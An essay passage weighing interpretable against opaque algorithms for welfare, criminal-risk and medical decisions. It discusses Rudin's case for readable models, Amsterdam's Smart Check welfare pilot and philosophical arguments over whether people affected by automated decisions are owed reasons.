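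Rudin starts from the premise that a simple explanation could replace the opaque model if the two always agreed, and Fleisher accepts this too. Any explanation that doesn't always agree with the model is sometimes wrong about it. One that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and a claimant can't tell whether their own decision is among those.

Fleisher defends such explanations even though they only approximate the opaque model, so Rudin must also claim that interpretable models are often just as accurate. Where that is true, the office loses no accuracy by switching and has no reason to settle for an approximation.

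An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works, as in Zerilli's example of a model that never receives a prisoner's race. ProPublica journalists fitted a formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, the secret risk tool in the Loomis case, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS, like Zerilli's model, may not use race.

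The argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. The counterfactual "With an on-time report, your score would have been 35" is exactly true because the office gets the number by running the model, but it could never replace the formula. Rudin criticizes counterfactuals for a different reason, that the lender rarely knows whether saving more or finding a better job would be easier for the applicant. A true local explanation also reveals little about other cases unless the model is simple or the explanation is known to hold for similar people.

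A short model has practical advantages too. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a person's form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With three inputs, it is 3%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would if they could read the model.

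### Why a simple model may exist

Researchers call the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the *Rashomon set*, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose late income reports and late payslips go together in 98% of claims. Models that use either fact, or any mixture of the two, would give different results only in the other 2%. Real records contain many such overlaps, and past cases are limited, so it's often impossible to identify one best model from the data. Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

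The fact that many models can be equally accurate is a reason to look for a simple one, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Thousands of neural networks might recognise dogs equally well and all be too long to read.

The choice between equally accurate models also matters to the people they classify. Two models that each classify 80 of 100 claims correctly can disagree on as many as 40. Rudin sees the freedom to choose between such models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But when the office picks a model, it also partly decides which claimants to investigate, and it should have to defend that choice.

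### Points and curves

A points-based score is a short list of items with whole-number points. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the items and the points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| At least five prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
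| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The predicted risks that go with the totals follow a simple formula:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − points))

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record has 0 points and a predicted risk of 26.9%.

Doctors have made hundreds of scores like this by hand. RiskSLIM instead searches for the points that minimise

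prediction error + λ × number of items used

The developers choose λ, the penalty for each extra item. If the error were the share of wrong predictions, a λ of 0.01 would allow another item only if it reduced that share by at least one percentage point. Each item can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10, so there are 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, ways to assign points to 20 possible items. The algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to avoid trying them all.

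The prison score treats everyone aged 25 to 39 alike. An explainable boosting machine is more flexible, because it learns a whole curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a starting value, each f with one number is the curve for one feature, and the last terms cover a few pairs of features. The benefits formula has the same form, with 30AB as its only pair term.

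The algorithm learns the curves by cycling through the features thousands of times. At each step it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It then picks the pairs of features that best account for the errors that are left and fits them the same way.

Suppose such a model starts a welfare applicant at −0.4, adds 0.5 for their savings, 0.3 for having three addresses on file, and 0.1 for the combination. The total is 0.5, which converts to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. The model computes its output from these contributions, so nobody has to estimate them with a separate method. They still involve a comparison, because the curves are usually centred on the average applicant, so "0.3 for three addresses" means 0.3 more than average.

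### Tables, pictures and words

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of recorded facts. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. An interpretable model performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

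Some of these examples come from Rudin's own projects, and all are several years old. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 datasets, explainable boosting machines ranked below the best boosted trees and neural networks. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, has also raised the standard of accuracy for small datasets.

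The accuracy gaps are often small, but in an office with 10,000 claims, one percentage point is 100 claims. Rudin is right that nobody should assume a trade-off, but an office has to compare the models on its own data before ruling one out.

Opaque models have a much clearer advantage with images, speech and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a list of points for pixels would be useless. Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. However, ordinary network layers still calculate the similarities, so a viewer can see which two heads the network matched but not why. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem, because ordinary layers predict the concepts from the image.

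No model short enough to read comes close to a large language model at interpreting free text. A dispatch service could make the last step of its classifier readable, but an opaque model would still have to turn the caller's speech into facts.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried an interpretable model, Smart Check, on a task much like that of the invented benefits office. The city's caseworkers check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the real errors.

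Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the city chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check over more opaque algorithms. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

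The city then tested it on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and found that it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. How unfair a model looks depends on the measure, as figures for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show:

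| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

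The developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases that had merited investigation more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for sound cases. The gap between the groups almost disappeared, though the model became less fair to full-time parents. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

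The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

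Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to +6.9 percentage points.

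### What the city still had to measure

Because the model was readable, journalists could make up an applicant and see which facts raised the score. An applicant with a wrong address on file could have learned that the address affected their score. The city also consulted its Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients, and dropped age and some other variables after hearing the council's objections. This consultation required only a list of the features, which a city can publish for an opaque model too.

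The curves could not reveal the bias. A curve for addresses shows how much a third address adds to the score, but not which groups have three addresses or how often the model is wrong about them. To find the bias, the city had to count errors in each group, and the same tests would have worked on a neural network. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city and got back totals.

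Being readable also did not make the model acceptable to the people it would screen. The Participation Council called for the experiment to end, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Most of the council's objections would apply to any model that scored applicants.

Public documentation can also be clear but out of date. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, still lists better judgement than staff and more equal treatment among the model's advantages. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended, but it includes none of the pilot's results.

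The city did not pilot an opaque model alongside this one, so the failure isn't evidence that an opaque model would have done better. The city went back to caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in its own analysis. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council, describes having a second person check each decision and offering staff training on prejudice. Both precautions are sensible, but a second person checking one file can't see a pattern that spans thousands of files.

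### When a readable model is too much to read

Being able to read a model does not always help people use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions, which were the same either way.

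People who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload. Smart Check had 15 curves, nearly twice as many as the number of features in their larger model and more than the seven or so items that Rudin suggests people can handle at once.

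This is a good reason not to put the whole formula on a caseworker's screen, which could instead show a warning when a claim has an unusual combination of facts. It is a weaker reason not to publish the formula, because an auditor or a claimant's lawyer has more time to study it.

Rudin also suggests models that are long overall but give each person a short reason. A lender might refuse anyone who meets any of more than a hundred conditions, such as having four bad debts, or having one bad debt and a short credit history. The applicant needs to see only the condition they met. If they met two, the lender should show both.

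### Readable rules that are hard to defend

The three rules that performed as well as COMPAS predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Among 19-year-olds with no record, the model therefore predicts an arrest for every man but for no women. Many people would consider this rule unjust, even though anyone can read it.

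Rudin's best reply is that at least everyone can see the problem. A neural network could treat young men the same way without anyone noticing, but a judge could object to this rule as readily as Judge Twala objected to South Africa's bank check.

Other rules are harder to judge. A boosting machine might raise a person's score at three addresses and lower it at four because of a few odd cases in the training data. An official could describe this rule accurately without being able to give any reason for the pattern. Developers can require that the score never fall as the number of addresses rises, which makes the rule easier to defend but may reduce accuracy. Somebody still has to justify counting addresses at all.

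That justification depends on the purpose of the check. An expert committee convened by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit concluded in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023) that cities may use algorithms to select welfare recipients for re-examination only under strict conditions, and that the purpose of the re-examination should guide which criteria are acceptable. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) warns that harm from government risk profiling falls unevenly and is likely to particularly disadvantage already marginalised groups.

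Publishing a rule may also help people get around it. Rudin replies that people can't game a well-designed score in a harmful way, because raising a credit score, for instance, should require becoming more creditworthy. This reply works less well for fraud checks, where an applicant who knows that addresses count might leave one off the form.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to enforce, but a company selling an opaque model has little reason to build a strong competitor to it. The office buying the model or an independent auditor should therefore build the interpretable one.

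## Is a proven track record enough, or is a person owed reasons?

No interpretable model can extract facts from a caller's speech, so a dispatch service that wants automatic alerts has to rely partly on an opaque one. It can still defend the alerts by showing how often they are right. Some philosophers think a good enough record is all anyone should ask of an opaque model. Others think a person disadvantaged by a decision should get reasons, however good the record is.

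### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that doctors should judge an opaque diagnostic tool much as they judge a drug, by testing whether it works. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) reports that London concluded that demanding explanations of all automated clinical decisions is misguided, since many well-tested medical recommendations have no good explanation either.

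A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues applied similar reasoning to medical AI in 2021. They argued that current explanation methods can't reliably explain a decision about one patient, and that hospitals should rely on rigorous testing instead. They still considered the methods useful for auditing a model as a whole.

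That same year, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. Evidence that a computer model is reliable comes from checking the software and its results, testing whether the results are robust, reviewing past successes and failures, and consulting experts. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. A doctor who trusts a prognosis still has to ask whether the treatment suits the patient.

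### What the tests have to cover

Huang and Grote explain that a good test score predicts good performance only if the test set is large enough and its cases resemble those the model will be used on. The second condition fails when a hospital buys a new scanner or a government changes its benefit rules. This weakens the comparison with drugs, because aspirin works in much the same way in the next hospital, while a classifier's inputs depend on local equipment, forms and habits. A classifier therefore needs testing at each new site, and again after conditions there change.

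An overall figure can also hide poor performance on one group. Suppose a dispatch classifier catches 950 of 1,000 cardiac arrests, including 873 of the 900 reported in a local accent and 77 of the 100 reported in a foreign accent. It misses 3% of the first group and 23% of the second.

A classifier's accuracy is hard to test for small groups. A group that accounted for 1% of Copenhagen's cardiac arrests would have had about 11 during the trial's 16 months. Even if the classifier had detected all 11, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as about 24% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

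A model can pass all these tests and still predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. More tests of its cost predictions would not have revealed this.

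Tests of a model must also include the people who use it. A classifier in Copenhagen recognised more cardiac arrests than emergency dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised.

Few patients or claimants could run any of these tests, so experts have to. Huang and Grote think the public is entitled to assurance that the experts have done so. Grote and Norbert Paulo propose a medical model for providing this assurance, in which independent institutions check that a system is safe.

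### A good record and a wrong decision

Suppose the benefits office gets a much better classifier and uses it to refuse claims outright, and 95% of the refusals are right. Out of 1,000 refused claimants, 50 should have been paid. Quoting the 95% figure to all 1,000 will not help any of them find out whether they are among the 50. If 30 of the 50 have a wrong date or amount on file, a letter that mentions the date or amount could prompt those 30 to come forward.

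Statistics about a group can also be an unfair basis for a decision about one person. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams, many British pupils received automatically calculated grades that depended partly on how well their school was expected to do. An excellent pupil at a weak school could lose a grade because of other pupils' results, even if the grades were accurate on average.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a similar point about courts in 1977. In his example, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator is therefore slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Yet it seems wrong to order a spectator to pay on that evidence alone.

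A reliabilist can reply that decisions given with reasons are sometimes wrong too. If caseworkers who give reasons are wrong in 150 of 1,000 refusals, appeals have to correct 100 of those mistakes to match the unexplained classifier's 50. An office that insisted on reasons for their own sake could leave more people without money they were due. This reply is strong when the office has to choose between accuracy and reasons, but weaker if it can keep the better classifier and also tell people which facts and rules led to the refusal.

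### Planning, complaining and having a say

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) makes the most influential argument for a moral right to explanation, which rests on more than counting errors. The paper treats rights as limits on what powerful people and institutions may do. A limit qualifies as a right if it is needed to protect an important and widely shared interest without being too burdensome.

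The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, which is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes and unfair treatment. This ability matters most in institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as the courts, the welfare system and the labour market.

Vredenburgh's main example of missing explanations comes from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs over their ratings and could not find anyone to explain why. They could not tell what they should have done differently or whether there was anything to contest.

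Evidence of a problem is often not enough for this purpose. A job applicant might learn that an employer rejected them because of their credit score. Unless the applicant knows that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, they can't object that it is a doubtful sign of that.

Vredenburgh asks institutions to state the rule in general terms, why it is appropriate, and what people can generally do to meet it, but not to explain every calculation. Australia's automated welfare debts show how much people can learn from a general rule. The government worked out people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no income and had correctly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct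 mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

That worked because the method was simple. A neural network may have no short rule to publish, and a simpler model that imitates it will sometimes misrepresent it. Vredenburgh accepts this and varies the requirement. When the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, it must not use an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to understand how to comply. When it is distributing other benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough.

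### Power that the public can check

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* starts from the public instead of the individual. Governments and companies use opaque models to exercise power over people. Even if they use it well, they must keep to proper limits (legitimacy) and have the right to exercise it at all (authority). Lazar argues that both conditions depend on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise the power must be able to tell whether they are met.

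In one of Lazar's examples, a town appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer system that keeps no record of its choices. One constable tells a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable may have been chosen properly but cannot show it, and Lazar thinks the passer-by therefore has no reason to obey.

On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community. They need not explain each decision as they make it, but they must be able to explain the system to any reasonably competent citizen. Their explanation must cover the rules the system applies, the data behind it, whether it treats similar people alike, and who authorised it. They should also be able to say whether a tiny change in the input, or an equally accurate model, would have produced a different answer.

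A track record can't replace giving a person reasons, for the same reason that people may object to a wise and kindly dictator. In *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, Binns similarly asks decision-makers to justify a system's outputs by the democratic ideal of public reason, which roughly means using principles that citizens with different values could accept.

Lazar explains why a city should publish what its dispatch software does, but the argument is weaker support for the view that an individual claimant is owed an explanation. A parliament could examine a benefits system thoroughly and approve it, and a claimant could still never learn why their payment stopped.

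*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes the more practical point that people may refuse to accept a system that works well if they can't see its rules or challenge it. Where explaining each decision isn't feasible, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles for the whole system, sending short letters giving reasons when much is at stake, and offering a second look. But acceptance is a risky measure of success, because the court experiment in Dublin suggested that an explanation can make people less likely to appeal without helping them check their own case.

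### Can anyone supply these reasons, or use them?

Taylor thinks the case for a right to explanation has three problems. It may be impossible to tell which factors made a difference in a complex model. Some of the questions people ask are requests for reasons, and a machine has none. And meeting the demand would require banks, hospitals and public offices to reveal far more than anyone has asked of their human staff.

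The first problem seems overstated for individual decisions, because an office can change one fact and run the model again. This identifies a factor that made a difference, though it won't reveal everything.

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of their short loan history. The applicant may want to know whether a long loan history is a sign of careful borrowing or merely goes along with being rich. Rerunning the model won't answer that, but the bank chose to use the model, so the applicant can ask it to defend using loan history. Taylor objects that companies usually hide their reasons too. That is true, but a court or regulator can order them to disclose their reasons. If the bank's only reason is that the pattern appeared in past data, that is important for the applicant to know.

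Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a lender's model consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing how it does so. This approach works well for patterns across many people, but Taylor admits it is unclear how well it would protect an individual's ability to plan. Huang and Grote object that it leaves out individual agency altogether.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to get, or not the best way to achieve what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right to one.

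The benefits office example gives them some support, since printing the three recorded facts in every letter would expose a wrongly logged date without explaining the formula. But rarity alone is a weak argument against a right. Most criminal defendants may well be guilty, yet all of them get to hear the evidence. A stronger argument would be that a simpler safeguard catches the same mistakes, but printing the facts would not reveal a mistaken rule.

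Grote and Paulo doubt that laypeople could use the explanations. According to Huang and Grote, they argue that interpreting one correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. This argument is persuasive for a list of Shapley values but much less so for a statement like "your report reached us on 14 March". Using that statement takes an ability to reason about how past events could have gone differently, which psychologists have found children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve.

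In response, Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received "failure to cooperate" notices and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which paper or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could. The experts would cost money, but so does any appeals system, and they would help most with the complicated cases that worry Grote and Paulo.

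Samuel Dishaw's *The Right to Justification* (2025) replaces the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw thinks that informed self-advocacy cannot ground the right by itself, and that the justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. This partly avoids Taylor's second problem, since an office can have reasons even if its model has none. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) likewise argues that people who contest a decision need its rationale as well as information about the system. Fleisher's point about the bank still applies, so the office has to show that it acted on the reasons it gives.

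### Do people ask more of machines than of officials?

John Zerilli and three colleagues complained of a double standard in 2019. As Müller (2020) summarises it in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, people demand a high level of explanation from machines, although humans sometimes fail to reach that level themselves.

Lazar replies that institutional explanations never depended on knowing an official's private thoughts. A caseworker can say which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, who authorised them and whether they treated similar claims alike. An office that uses a classifier can answer the same questions. On this view, both must meet the same standard. Much current practice fails it, but meeting it doesn't require anyone to follow a neural network's arithmetic.

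Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further, arguing that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. One reason is scale. If one of an office's 50 caseworkers wrongly treats every late report as suspicious, the mistake affects about 200 of the office's 10,000 claims, whereas a classifier with the same fault applies it to all 10,000. Lazar points out that the COMPAS developer's choice of one definition of fairness over another can affect dozens of jurisdictions.

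Machines also make mistakes that people do not expect. A supervisor can often guess how a tired or prejudiced caseworker might go wrong, but for years nobody suspected that an image classifier was recognising horses by a watermark.

Both points justify stricter requirements for machines, mostly in the form of more testing. A letter to one claimant would be a poor way to discover a fault that affects thousands. The same tests might well be worth running on caseworkers, since Amsterdam found its caseworkers' mistakes only when it counted them.

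### A cardiac-arrest alert and a refused benefit

Most people would probably accept an unexplained cardiac-arrest alert if the system had a good enough record, but object to an unexplained refusal of benefits. This might also be a double standard, or the two cases might differ in a relevant way.

Consent does not explain the difference between the patient and the claimant. A patient whose heart has stopped has agreed to nothing. The claimant signed an application, but Lazar argues that consent counts only if the person has a reasonable alternative, and someone without an income hardly has one. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a right to explanation on trust and reject the idea that consent is a single, completed transaction. Even on their broader view, the patient has consented less than the claimant.

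Whether a mistake can be reversed helps explain when reasons are useful, but it is a poor measure of how serious the mistake is. A missed cardiac arrest is usually fatal, while an office can pay a wrongly refused benefit later. That difference would seem to give the patient the stronger claim to reasons, but only the benefit claimant can use them in time. The claimant may need them quickly, because back pay does not undo an eviction.

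State power explains more of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Copenhagen's emergency service is also public. The service uses the alert to send help, while the benefits office uses its power to withhold money the claimant may be legally entitled to. Customers also want reasons when a private bank refuses them a mortgage.

Lazar's reply to the medical examples comes closer to an answer. Patients can often do without explanations because researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same result. The dispatcher and the patient also want the same result, and a registry later confirms whether there was a cardiac arrest. A benefits office, by contrast, may be trying to save money, and it learns little about its mistakes if it never reviews the claims it refuses.

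The two decisions also differ in what makes them correct. A judgment that a heart has stopped is correct if the heart has stopped, whatever the reasons behind the judgment. Whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit depends on how the rules apply to the facts, so nobody can check a refusal without working out the reasons for or against it. Testing a benefits classifier therefore requires people who can give reasons, at least for the sample of claims used in the test.

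Even a well-tested alert needs some public justification. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends the use of opaque medical tools, at least lower-risk ones, if they pass rigorous performance tests and an administrative body reviews them. That body can then give the public its reasons for allowing a tool, without anyone having to explain each output. This seems right for the Copenhagen alert once there is evidence of a benefit, which the trial did not provide.

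Small changes to the two cases affect who is owed reasons. When Seattle's software prompts a dispatcher to send a caller to a nurse line, the decision is still medical and urgent, but the caller may not get an ambulance. The caller or their family then has much the same claim to reasons as someone who has lost a benefit. If the benefits office instead used its classifier only to approve claims quickly, and sent the rest to caseworkers, few people would ask why the computer had approved them, but those still waiting for a caseworker three months later might want to know why it had not approved theirs.
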